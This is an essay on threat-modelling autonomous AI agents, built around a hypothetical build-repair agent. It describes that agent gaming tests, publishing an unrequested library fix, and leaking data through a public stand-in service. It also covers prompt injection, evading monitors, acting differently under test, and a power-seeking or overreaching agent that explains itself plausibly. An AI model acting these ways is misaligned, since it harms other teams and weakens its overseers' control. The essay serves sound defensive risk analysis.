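# Modelling the unpredictable actions of autonomous AI agents in security and risk analysis

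## What a threat model assumes about the things it describes

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system's security, preferably while the system is still being designed, and deciding what to do about it. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, what could harm it and how, and what the builders have done in response. Software companies developed the practice for programs that carry out fixed instructions. Many now also run AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser and choose their own next step in pursuit of a task. An agent with a legitimate task may take a step that nobody listed among the things that could go wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to represent that possibility, and the older method's assumptions help explain why they are needed.

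### How people make a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a group of fifteen practitioners, boils the practice down to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough. The vocabulary behind the second question is older. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft memo, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the unfortunate characteristic that lets the threat occur, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit it. (People also use "threat" for the attacker in person, as Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, points out. Here it means the occurrence.)

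OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide from a software-security foundation, uses a college library's website as its worked example. The analysts first list the assets, which are the things an attacker would want, including login details, personal data, the site's availability and the ability to run code on its server. They also list the entry points through which anyone can reach the application, and the trust levels, which are the access rights it grants to different parties. The library's website has nine trust levels, from the anonymous visitor to the database administrator.

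The analysts then draw a data-flow diagram. Circles stand for processes (running programs), parallel lines for stored data, arrows for moving data, and rectangles for external people and systems. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where the two sides have different levels of privilege. According to Shostack, a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. The analysts list the threats to each element, rank them, and choose countermeasures, starting with the highest-ranked threats.

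The ranking depends on likelihood and impact. OWASP defines risk as the probability that a "threat agent" (an attacker, not an AI) will exploit a vulnerability to cause an impact on the application. Shostack was wary of putting figures on risk. He complained that DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft had added to its method, seemed to supply numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgement look like a calculation.

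### STRIDE at the login page

To list the threats to an element, an analyst needs to know what kinds to look for. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo supplied a checklist of six, known as STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the memo revolutionary because it was the first to give the search for threats a structure. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft security staff, explained how to apply the checklist to each element of the diagram. Data stores and data flows are subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, outside parties to spoofing and repudiation, and processes to all six.

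The library's login function is a process. It takes a username and password, compares them with the ones in the database, and lets the user in or doesn't. Run through the checklist, it gives something like this:

| Threat | What could happen at the login service | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody logs in with a stolen password | Authentication |
| Tampering | Somebody types database commands into the username box and alters the table of users | Integrity |
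| Repudiation | A user does something forbidden, then denies having logged in, and no record contradicts them | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Somebody learns from the error messages which usernames exist | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Somebody floods the service with attempts until real users can't get in | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | A student doctors a request and comes out with a librarian's rights | Authorisation |

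Every row assumes a human attacker. The login function may well be badly written, and the tampering row depends on a programmer forgetting to check what users type. But such a flaw does nothing until the right input arrives, and an engineer who finds it first can fix it. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up at random. A developer might dismiss it as too rare to matter in ordinary use, but it matters for security because an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it. So the likelihoods in the ranking are mostly judgements about how many people would want to carry out each attack and how hard it would be for them.

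The diagram's symbols reflect the same division. Shostack's table defines an external entity as "Things outside your control" and a process as just "Code". The library example gives the web server's process its own trust level because the process holds rights over the database, and it lists the ability to run code as that process among the assets an attacker could gain. The example does not cover what the web server might decide to do with its rights, which is correct for a web server.

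These methods cover more than harm done by strangers. Hernan and colleagues note that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access, and Kohnfelder and Garg count data corruption by faulty code as a form of tampering. After their six categories, Kohnfelder and Garg add threats that software alone cannot deal with. These include privilege misuse, where a user with administrative access breaks security procedures, and the rogue administrator, against whom they admit a product can do very little. They also include trust abuse, where software from a trusted source violates a user's privacy, whether or not anyone meant it to. The assumption is therefore that people, inside or outside the organisation, make choices and that code just carries out its instructions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* comes close to this when it describes traditional threat modelling as focused on predictable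 code paths and deterministic behaviour, and adds that AI systems break many of those assumptions.

### What an agent is

An agent is code, and in the sense that matters here it is also outside its owner's control. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" is important because nobody writes down the sequence of steps beforehand. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the model receives an input and produces an action, often a call to a tool, and the tool's output goes back to the model as new input.

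An invented coding agent, the build-repair agent, serves as the example throughout. A software team has a failing build, the automated procedure that turns source code into a working program and runs its tests, and instructs the agent to make it pass. The agent has internet access and a shell, which lets it run any command on its machine. It also has a credential for the company's package registry, the server from which all the company's projects download shared libraries. The team supplied the credential so that the agent could download private libraries, but it also lets its holder publish new versions of them.

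Its way of choosing has a standard description. Let *h* be the history so far: the task, every action the agent has taken, and everything it has seen in reply. The agent's policy, π, gives a probability to each possible next action *a*:

π(*a* | *h*) = P(next action is *a*, given history *h*)

Saying that an agent "chooses" an action need only mean that the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the surrounding software usually draws one of them. Suppose the build-repair agent has found that a test fails because a shared library returns dates in the wrong format. To use made-up figures, its policy at that point might assign 0.90 to changing the project's own code to work around the fault, 0.06 to going back to an older version of the library, 0.035 to editing the test, and 0.005 to repairing the library itself. The same notation covers the login function as a special case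 in which, for every history, one action has probability 1, and anyone who reads the code can find out which.

A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the actions, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on the replies, and *h*ₜ the history just before step *t*, then the probability of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

P(trajectory | task) = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · P(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

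The second factor is the environment, such as what the web page contained or whether the server was up. Even with a perfect description of the agent, an analyst would still have to predict the environment.

The rest depends on the last definition. An out-of-scope action is one that the agent is technically able to take at a given point but has no authority to take for its task. For the login function, engineers try to make the actions that are possible match the actions that are authorized, and security failures occur where they don't succeed. The build-repair agent is deliberately able to do more than it is authorized to do. It can run any command the machine will accept, but the limits of its authority depend mainly on what the people who wrote "make the build pass" had in mind, which they have probably never spelled out. A risk analyst would like to know the total probability of all trajectories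 that contain at least one out-of-scope action, weighted by the harm each would do. Calculating that sum directly would require a list of the trajectories.

### Three roles in one threat model

NIST's notice sets aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management. It then lists attacks on the model through the data it learns from or reads, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and the risk that an uncompromised model still behaves in a way that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same agent can therefore play three roles in a threat model.

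An AI agent is a component that can fail. For example, the build-repair agent's process can crash halfway through an update, or a bug in the software around the model can write the registry credential into a public log. The agent is also a target that an attacker can manipulate, for instance by hiding instructions in a library's documentation for a coding agent to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. It can also be a source of threat when nobody has attacked it. NIST says that models may take actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", and gives the example of specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that whoever set the goal did not want.

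The older method needs little change to cover the failing component, since it has always dealt with crashes and leaks. The manipulated target takes more work of a familiar kind, in which analysts draw a trust boundary between the agent and everything it reads, and treat what crosses the boundary as hostile. The agent that does harm unprompted is the hard case, and the rest of the discussion is about it. If the build-repair agent publishes a library that nobody asked it to touch, it has not impersonated anyone or raised its privileges, because its credential already allowed publishing. The registry checks the credential, finds it valid, and records the event accurately. An analyst could classify the result as tampering, but the usual controls against tampering would all have worked as designed. The closest match in the 1999 memo is privilege misuse, which Kohnfelder and Garg put outside their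 six categories.

Manipulated and unprompted actions are sometimes hard to distinguish. An agent that follows a bad tip posted in good faith on a web forum is acting on outside text, but nobody has attacked it. The distinction depends on whether there is an adversary whose aims an analyst could reason about, and in this case there isn't one.

Huang (2025) wrote in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance that February, "Traditional frameworks struggle to model the unpredictable actions of autonomous agents." This literature has mostly kept that statement of the problem. Huang added that threats arising from agents' independent decision-making are difficult to anticipate. He reviewed six existing frameworks, including STRIDE, and judged each useful but insufficient. To address this, he proposed MAESTRO, a seven-layer catalogue of threats to agents.

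The statement seems right, but the article does little to demonstrate it. Huang gives no case in which a team applied STRIDE to an agent and missed something. To illustrate the related problem of an agent whose goals have drifted from their purpose, he describes a stock-trading agent that has been "corrupted" and maximises losses, which sounds more like a manipulated target than an agent acting unprompted. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the answers to NIST's notice, provides better evidence that practitioners share the worry. Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they can't settle how large the gap is.

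### What gets onto the list

Suppose a competent threat modeller sits down with the build-repair agent. These five actions would very likely make the list:

1. The agent obeys instructions hidden in a library's documentation and sends the registry credential to a stranger.
2. It installs a malicious package whose name differs by one letter from the name of a real one.
3. It prints the credential in the build log, where the whole company can read it.
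4. It deletes files that the team needed, through a careless shell command.
5. It switches off the failing tests, so that the build passes and the fault remains.

The first two involve an attacker, and the next two are accidents. Only the fifth involves an agent that does harm in pursuit of its task without anyone inducing it to, and it is included because this kind of specification gaming is already notorious.

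The modeller would probably miss two other cases. In one, the agent traces the failure to the date-format fault in the shared library, which another team maintains. It downloads the source, corrects the fault, runs the tests, and publishes the new version to the registry. The build passes, but overnight every other project in the company that relies on the old format picks up the new version and breaks.

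In the other example, a test fails because an internal service it contacts is down. The agent writes a small stand-in for the service, puts it on a free public hosting site, and changes the project's shared settings to point there. The build passes again, and from then on each developer who runs the tests sends company data to a public address.

Nearly every step in these two sequences is something the team would want a coding agent to be able to do: download source, fix a bug, run tests, edit a settings file. If the team lists risks one tool at a time, first for the shell and then for the registry, it can approve each step without ever considering the whole sequence. A better modeller might have thought of both sequences, since neither is exotic once written down.

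The modeller could stay within the traditional method by treating the agent as an outside party, placing it on the far side of a trust boundary and counting anything its tools permit as a threat. Hernan and colleagues reduced everything on the client side to outside parties when they revised the diagram for their own example, because an attacker "is free to do whatever he or she chooses". The model would then include both of the missed actions, but it would also include every other command the shell accepts and every library the credential can overwrite, with no indication of which the agent is at all likely to try.

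## Theory: why an agent's choices are hard to list in advance

The modeller has to predict the agent's choices to identify the commands it might actually try. People who call agents unpredictable tend to mean several different things, and a remedy for one often leaves the others unchanged.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

An agent's actions are unpredictable partly because each one is usually drawn at random from its policy. Even with exactly the same history each time, the build-repair agent, with its made-up 0.005 chance of repairing the shared library, would do so in about one run out of 200. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) attributes this randomness to the model, since the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) is typically deterministic.

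The probabilities also depend on the whole history, including details that seem irrelevant. If the team asks the agent to "get the build green", or a log prints its warnings in a different order, the 0.005 might become 0.05. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, says that minor changes in wording or sampling settings can lead from the same state to radically different sequences of tool calls. Small differences can also grow, because each output becomes part of the next input. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives a physical example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so after 12 collisions an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. Differences between an agent's runs need not grow at a steady rate, and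 many small differences in a prompt probably have no lasting effect.

Another difficulty is the number of things the agent can do. Happe and his co-authors point out that a traditional tool for testing a network's defences has a list of possible actions that somebody could write down. No such list exists for the shell, since there are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ strings of a hundred printable characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but a great many are working commands, and a short command can download and run a long program. Su and colleagues note that an agent can also read documentation during a run and work out how to use a tool it has just come across, so even the set of tools isn't fixed.

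Someone typing at random would have the same enormous range of possible actions but would almost never repair a library. The agent might, because the team has given it a goal and left it to choose the means. It can get a passing build by fixing the code, deleting the test, or replacing the test program with a script that always reports success. Yampolskiy (2019) writes in *Unpredictability of AI* that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. He gives no count to support this, but it is easy to believe for a failing build.

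The agent also adapts to obstacles. If the registry refuses the corrected library because the version number is taken, the agent may choose another number or search the build server for an administrator's credential. So each control the modeller adds changes the problem the agent is solving, and may lead it to take actions it had no reason to take before. Testing can also change the agent's behaviour. If the team rehearses with a dummy registry that has "sandbox" in its address, the agent may publish freely because nothing seems to be at stake, or hold back because the set-up looks like a test. In either case, it may behave differently with the real registry.

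Finally, the agent may interact with other agents. Suppose the company has a second agent that installs new library versions in every project. That was harmless while only people published them. When the build-repair agent publishes its corrected library, the second agent installs it in forty projects. Their builds fail, and forty more build-repair agents start work, each with a credential for the registry. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue more generally that agents that are each provably safe can produce unsafe behaviour as a group. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, likewise warn that analysing systems in isolation makes such risks hard to predict.

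### Determinism is not predictability

A team can remove most of the randomness from an agent's choices by having the software always take the most probable output or reuse the same random numbers. In theory this changes little. Franco and Gershenson point out that any agent that makes random choices is equivalent to a deterministic one that reads random bits as part of its input. Fixing the sampling fixes only those bits. The agent then does the same thing whenever it has the same history, but the clock, the logs and the replies from other machines make an exact repeat unlikely. Experiments are needed to measure how much runs still vary. The agent also still has a huge number of possible actions and an open choice of means, and it still adapts and interacts with other agents.

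Removing the randomness from sampling can even make things worse. Suppose that in some history the most probable action is to publish the corrected library, with probability 0.4. An agent that samples publishes it in about two runs out of five, while an agent that always takes the most probable action publishes it every time.

A program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the program is short, fully deterministic and open to inspection. As a contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) put it, "Non-random systems produce surprises on their own". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above two and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but mathematicians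 have neither proved nor refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

### Predicting the win and not the moves

When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, his editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge came to think that any author who imagines a mind greater than his own faces this problem. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account and applies the problem to Deep Blue, the chess computer. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its exact moves, though they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the more confident people become in a chess program's strength, the surer they are of the final result,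 even though they are less sure of its next move.

This is different from being unsure about a random process, a contrast that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, drew in 2008. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the difference precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. An observer gives a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make in a position, and RandomBlue draws its move from those probabilities, so at every turn the observer has the same expectations about both players. Deep Blue, however, chooses a move only when it rates that move above all the others. When it makes a move that the observer thought very unlikely, the move is probably better than the observer realised, whereas an equally unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably just bad. The observer therefore expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The observer can give both players the same move probabilities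 and still expect different results because nobody can work out everything that beliefs about single moves imply about whole games.

For the build-repair agent, the argument supports a confident prediction that the build will pass, but that doesn't help a threat modeller. Only the result matters in chess, whereas in both cases the modeller missed, the agent did the damage while achieving its goal. The argument also depends on the observer knowing the goal and the player being good at reaching it. An agent may be mediocre at its job or interpret "make the build pass" in a way nobody intended.

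The list can still be more useful if it describes outcomes rather than the routes to them. "The agent obeys instructions hidden in a library's documentation and sends the credential to a stranger" describes a route. A more capable agent finds more routes, so a list of them goes out of date as models improve. "Another team's software breaks" and "company data reaches a public server" describe outcomes, and those two entries would have covered both missed cases without the modeller thinking of a date format or a stand-in service. Work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, cited by Yampolskiy, gives some reason to expect the coarser description to be more manageable. They found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarse-grained level even though nobody can shortcut the computation of their details.

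Listing by outcome has its own drawbacks. An entry such as "another team's software breaks" doesn't show where to put a control, and its likelihood is hard to estimate without some idea of how the agent might cause it. The modeller also has to think of everything worth protecting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a similar point about chess programs, which surprise their opponents but generally do nothing except play chess. An agent with a shell and internet access has no such obvious limit on what it can affect.

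### What the impossibility arguments prove

Some authors go further and claim to prove that nobody can predict advanced AI. Yampolskiy argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

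The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system must be as smart as it is. Someone who is bad at chess can learn a chess program's next move by running a second copy on the same position, so *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid". The proof that nobody can predict all of a system's decisions also shows only that there is at least one nobody can predict, and that decision may be harmless. Finally, the proof applies only to systems smarter than any person, which the build-repair agent need not be.

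Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, which is most of what a risk analyst wants. But he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow either, because people can sometimes rule out a harm without predicting the actions that could lead to it, as the novice does with the chessboard.

He also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, which he paraphrases as meaning that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The exact statement, as Franco and Gershenson give it, concerns sets of programs. Write φₑ for the function that program *e* computes, and let *C* be a set of programs that depends only on what they compute:

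if φₑ = φₑ′, then *e* ∈ *C* exactly when *e*′ ∈ *C*

Then an algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether it belongs to *C* exists only if *C* is empty or contains every program.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever publish a library (counting publication as part of the program's output). For any program *x* and input *w*, we could write a new program that first runs *x* on *w* internally and, if that finishes, publishes a library. The new program publishes exactly when *x* halts on *w*. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

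Yampolskiy's paraphrase omits the important words "for every program". The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving something about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints a zero will never publish a library. Similarly, if the team swaps the build-repair agent's credential for one that permits only downloads, an engineer can show from the registry's access check that the agent will never publish with that credential, whatever the model outputs. Operating systems have long used this kind of restriction. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a proof about a given system, as the Goldbach program shows.

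In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that, by the same theorem, no method can settle whether an arbitrary model is aligned (whether its outputs meet a given standard for its inputs). They argue that engineers should instead build systems from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and ensure that the system always reaches a stopping point in finite time. Whether anyone can build a useful coding agent this way is an open question, and probably harder than the theoretical one.

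Real runs do stop, if only because the team sets a time limit. In principle, anyone can find out what a program does within that limit by running it. Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut, because a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take essentially the whole time limit. Franco and Gershenson find that when context, values and running time are bounded, the safety of an agent becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. For the build-repair agent, repeating one run takes about as much work as the original run, but covering every reply the environment might give takes far more. With ten possible replies at each of 200 steps, there are 10²⁰⁰ histories to check.

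These are worst-case results that rely on contrived programs. For any proposed predictor, Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that consults it, then does something dangerous if the predictor classifies the agent as safe and something harmless if it classifies the agent as unsafe. Nobody would deploy that agent, although it slightly resembles one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs, found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical", and does not claim that deployed agents fail. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, arguing from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. But Turing's theorem applies equally to ordinary programming languages, and programmers can predict what most of their programs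 will do well enough for commercial use.

### One chance in ten thousand

So statistical prediction survives the impossibility proofs. It has a practical difficulty instead, which is that companies run agents a great many times. Let *p* be the chance that a single run contains some out-of-scope action. If *n* runs are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one occurrence is

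1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 50,000, the chance that the action occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the expected number of occurrences is five. Yet a team that tried the agent 1,000 times before releasing it would have had only a 9.5% chance of seeing the action. A 95% chance would have required about 30,000 trials.

Runs of the same model on similar tasks are seldom fully independent. Suppose the 50,000 runs come in 500 batches of 100, where every run in a batch meets the same conditions, and each batch has a 1-in-10,000 chance of meeting conditions that make all 100 agents misbehave. Each run still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of misbehaving, and the expected number of misbehaving runs is still five. But the chance that any run misbehaves falls to about 4.9%, and if one does, so do the other 99 in its batch. In the extreme case, where all 50,000 runs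 are copies of one another, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that every run misbehaves, and otherwise none does.

Doubt about *p* has a similar effect. A team might think *p* is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 5,000. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one occurrence in 50,000 runs is about 50%, because an occurrence is almost certain if the higher value is right and impossible if *p* is zero. One incident can also change the chance of another. If an agent posts its trick on a shared message board, other agents become more likely to use it, but if the team notices the incident and withdraws the credential, a second one becomes less likely.

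### Actions on the list and actions off it

This arithmetic assumes that somebody has named the action whose probability is *p*. Suppose the modeller has listed three responses to the date-format fault: changing the project's code, returning to an older version of the library, and editing the test. She doesn't know which one the agent will choose in the next run, but probability works well for this ordinary kind of uncertainty. She can estimate the probability of each response, compare her estimates with how often the agent chooses each one in a hundred runs, and correct them.

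The fourth response, repairing the library itself, isn't on her list. If her three probabilities add up to 1, she has given it a probability of zero without considering it. Her hundred runs may not help, since a hundred independent runs will miss an action with a probability of 0.005 about 60% of the time. The agent's policy assigned a probability to the repair all along, but she left it off her list. This kind of ignorance has little to do with randomness, because the outcomes of a random die roll are easy to list in advance, and even a fully deterministic agent can do something that nobody listed.

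Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI systems can generate failure paths that standard diagrams leave out. They separate "known unknowns", which are acknowledged gaps in understanding, from "unknown unknowns", which nobody has foreseen, and recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk for the unknown unknowns. The modeller could do this by adding a line for "anything else" and giving it a probability, perhaps based on how often new kinds of action have turned up so far. But a risk estimate also needs a severity, and she can't say how much harm "anything else" would do without knowing what it is.

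## Expert judgement: threat catalogues and probability estimates

The modeller can shrink her "anything else" entry by using existing threat catalogues and methods for estimating probabilities. Security specialists have published catalogues of threats to agents, which an analyst can use, like STRIDE, as a reminder of what to look for. Risk analysts offer methods for estimating the probability of the threats she finds. Both the catalogues and the methods rely heavily on expert judgement because there is no long record of agent failures to count.

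### Seven layers of an agent

MAESTRO, the framework that Huang proposed in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats to each. For the build-repair agent, the layers look something like this:

| Layer | In the build-repair agent's case | A listed threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that picks the next command | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
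| 2. Data operations | The documentation and old build logs it searches | Somebody tampers with the data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The scaffold that connects the model to the shell | A component contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The build server, and the container (a sealed-off software environment) in which the agent runs | Somebody plants malicious code in the container |
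| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of its commands, and whoever watches it | Somebody feeds the monitors false data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI reviewer that screens its commands | An attacker slips past the reviewer |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The second agent, which installs new library versions | An impostor poses as a legitimate agent |

An analyst first breaks the system into these layers and goes through the list of threats for each. She then looks for threats that cross layers, rates their likelihood and impact, plans controls, and keeps updating the threat model once the controls are running. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker gets in through the container (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which poisons the next update of the AI model (layer 1).

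This would help the modeller, because at layer 7 she has to ask which other agents interact with the registry, and she may well find the one that installs every new library version in forty projects. A data-flow diagram of the whole registry would also have shown that agent, but not everyone draws a diagram that broad.

The seven lists contain about 50 threats, and nearly all of them require an attacker or a mistake by whoever built or configured the system. Huang defines "agent tool misuse" as agents "being manipulated" into using their tools in unintended ways, so it doesn't cover the unrequested library repair. He also has an entry for misaligned goals that spread from one agent to another, but his example of a cause is poisoned data. No entry describes an agent that has working tools and hasn't been tampered with, but chooses a harmful way to do its job. Huang lists agent unpredictability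 first among the gaps in the older frameworks, but his new framework has no separate entry for it. He does recommend monitoring agents while they run, which might detect the publication after it has happened.

### Unpredictability as a risk factor

In April 2025, OWASP published the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* for systems in which several agents work together. MAESTRO's *Agentic Risk Factors*, a playbook that credits the guide, lists four properties for analysts to check at every layer: non-determinism, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. It describes these properties as amplifiers that make existing threats more dangerous, harder to detect and more likely to cascade, and states that they "are not threats themselves".

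All four have something to add about the build-repair agent's publication of a corrected library:

- Non-determinism means that a short rehearsal might miss the publication. The playbook adds that varying outputs make it hard to define the normal behaviour against which a monitor could raise an alarm.
- Autonomy means that nobody approves the publication. The playbook warns that agents may exceed their authority between one policy check and the next.
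- If all the company's agents share one registry credential, a problem of identity management, the registry's records can't show which of them published.
- The second agent treats the new version as a message from a trusted source and installs it.

These observations are sensible, but the modeller can make them only after she has thought of the publication. A factor that models unpredictability should change what she expects, either by adding an action to her list or by making one action seem more likely than another. Writing "non-determinism: high" next to the agent does neither, because she would write the same for an agent that publishes libraries every week and for one that never does. The playbook also gives no figures for any factor's amplifying effect.

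The factors are more useful as prompts. The warning about agents exceeding their authority could lead her to ask what the credential permits that the task doesn't need, which leads fairly directly to the publication. But the playbook goes too far when it claims that policy enforcement for such agents requires probabilistic guardrails instead of deterministic rules, since a download-only credential is a deterministic rule that still works.

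### Nine threats, mostly from attackers

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) offer a shorter catalogue called ATFAA. It groups nine threats into five domains: the agent's reasoning, its memory, its actions, the trust boundaries around it, and the people and systems that oversee it. They give each threat a STRIDE category and rate its likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection.

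| Threat | STRIDE category | Likelihood | Impact | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked reasoning | Tampering | High | Critical | Severe |
| Corrupted or drifting objectives | Tampering | Medium | Critical | High |
| Poisoned knowledge or memory | Tampering, information disclosure | High | Severe | Extreme |
| Unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege | High | Critical | High |
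| Manipulated use of computing resources | Denial of service | High | Medium | Low |
| Spoofed identities and exploited trust | Spoofing | High | Critical | High |
| Manipulation of people's trust in agents | Spoofing | Very high | Severe | Extreme |
| Flooding of human and automated oversight | Denial of service | High | Severe | Medium |
| Evasion of oversight and blurred responsibility | Repudiation | Medium | Severe | Extreme |

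The fourth threat comes close to the cases that the modeller missed. Narajala and Narayan include sequences of operations that are harmless one by one but produce an unauthorised result when combined, which fairly describes downloading a library, fixing it, testing it and publishing it. However, their definition begins with attackers who manipulate the agent. Without the attackers, it would cover the build-repair agent exactly. The second threat also comes close, since it includes goals that shift gradually over many sessions, but Narajala and Narayan attribute the shift to manipulated feedback or staged interactions. The build-repair agent has a goal in the thin sense that its policy favours actions that lead to a passing build, and that goal doesn't change.

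All nine threats fit within STRIDE's six categories, but an analyst who had only STRIDE might not have thought of all nine. "Tampering" is a broad category, so a reminder that people can tamper with an agent's memory is useful.

The ratings are less helpful. Seven of the nine threats are rated high or above for likelihood, which barely ranks them, and two ratings ("very high" for likelihood and "severe" for detection) don't appear on the paper's own scales. The paper defines likelihood mainly by how much knowledge, access and skill a threat requires. That makes sense for an attack, but an agent that publishes a library unprompted requires no attacker's skill, and that alone is no reason to rate the event as likely. Seven security and AI specialists reviewed the catalogue. Narajala and Narayan call it primarily theoretical and leave systematic tests against real agents to later work.

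### Profiling the agent as the adversary

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) put the AI agent in the attacker's place. They use the Diamond Model, a four-part form that intelligence analysts fill in for hacking groups: the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it uses and its victims. They believe theirs is the first formal profile of this kind for an actor that isn't human. They chose the model partly because it depends on what analysts can observe and still works when some parts are blank.

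They fill in the form for two kinds of agent. The first is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer, copies itself to outside servers and accumulates computing power. They say this requires abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. The second is an agent that an institution has authorised and deployed, but that pursues its objective further than anyone intended. In their scenario, a defence ministry's logistics agent reroutes supplies in the name of efficiency and gives plausible explanations when people question it. After six months, a real disruption leaves front-line positions short of supplies.

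The build-repair agent fits the second profile well. The adversary is the company's own agent, and its capabilities are the shell and publishing credential the company gave it. The infrastructure belongs to the company, and the victims are the other teams. Bollinger and colleagues describe such an agent as trying to succeed at its task, not to compromise the institution. They add that the usual signs of an intrusion would be missing because every access is authorised, so monitoring has to rely on the agent's behaviour. The 14 security, intelligence and AI safety specialists they interviewed favoured two signs: an agent that does far more than the task requires, and sophistication out of proportion to a trivial goal. Publishing a new version of a company-wide library so that one build will pass is a decent example of the first.

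A profile of a hacking group helps analysts predict its next move because the group has a history of reusing certain tools and preferring certain targets. Bollinger and colleagues had to extrapolate because, as they wrote in June 2026, there was no confirmed loss-of-control incident against which to validate their frameworks. They also list ways in which a threat profile fits an AI agent badly: an agent has no associates to trace, its aims depend on training that may not be visible, and it could do in hours what takes people weeks. The company learns from such a profile where to look and what overreach might look like, but not which of the many permitted actions its agent is likely to choose.

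### Ranking the threats

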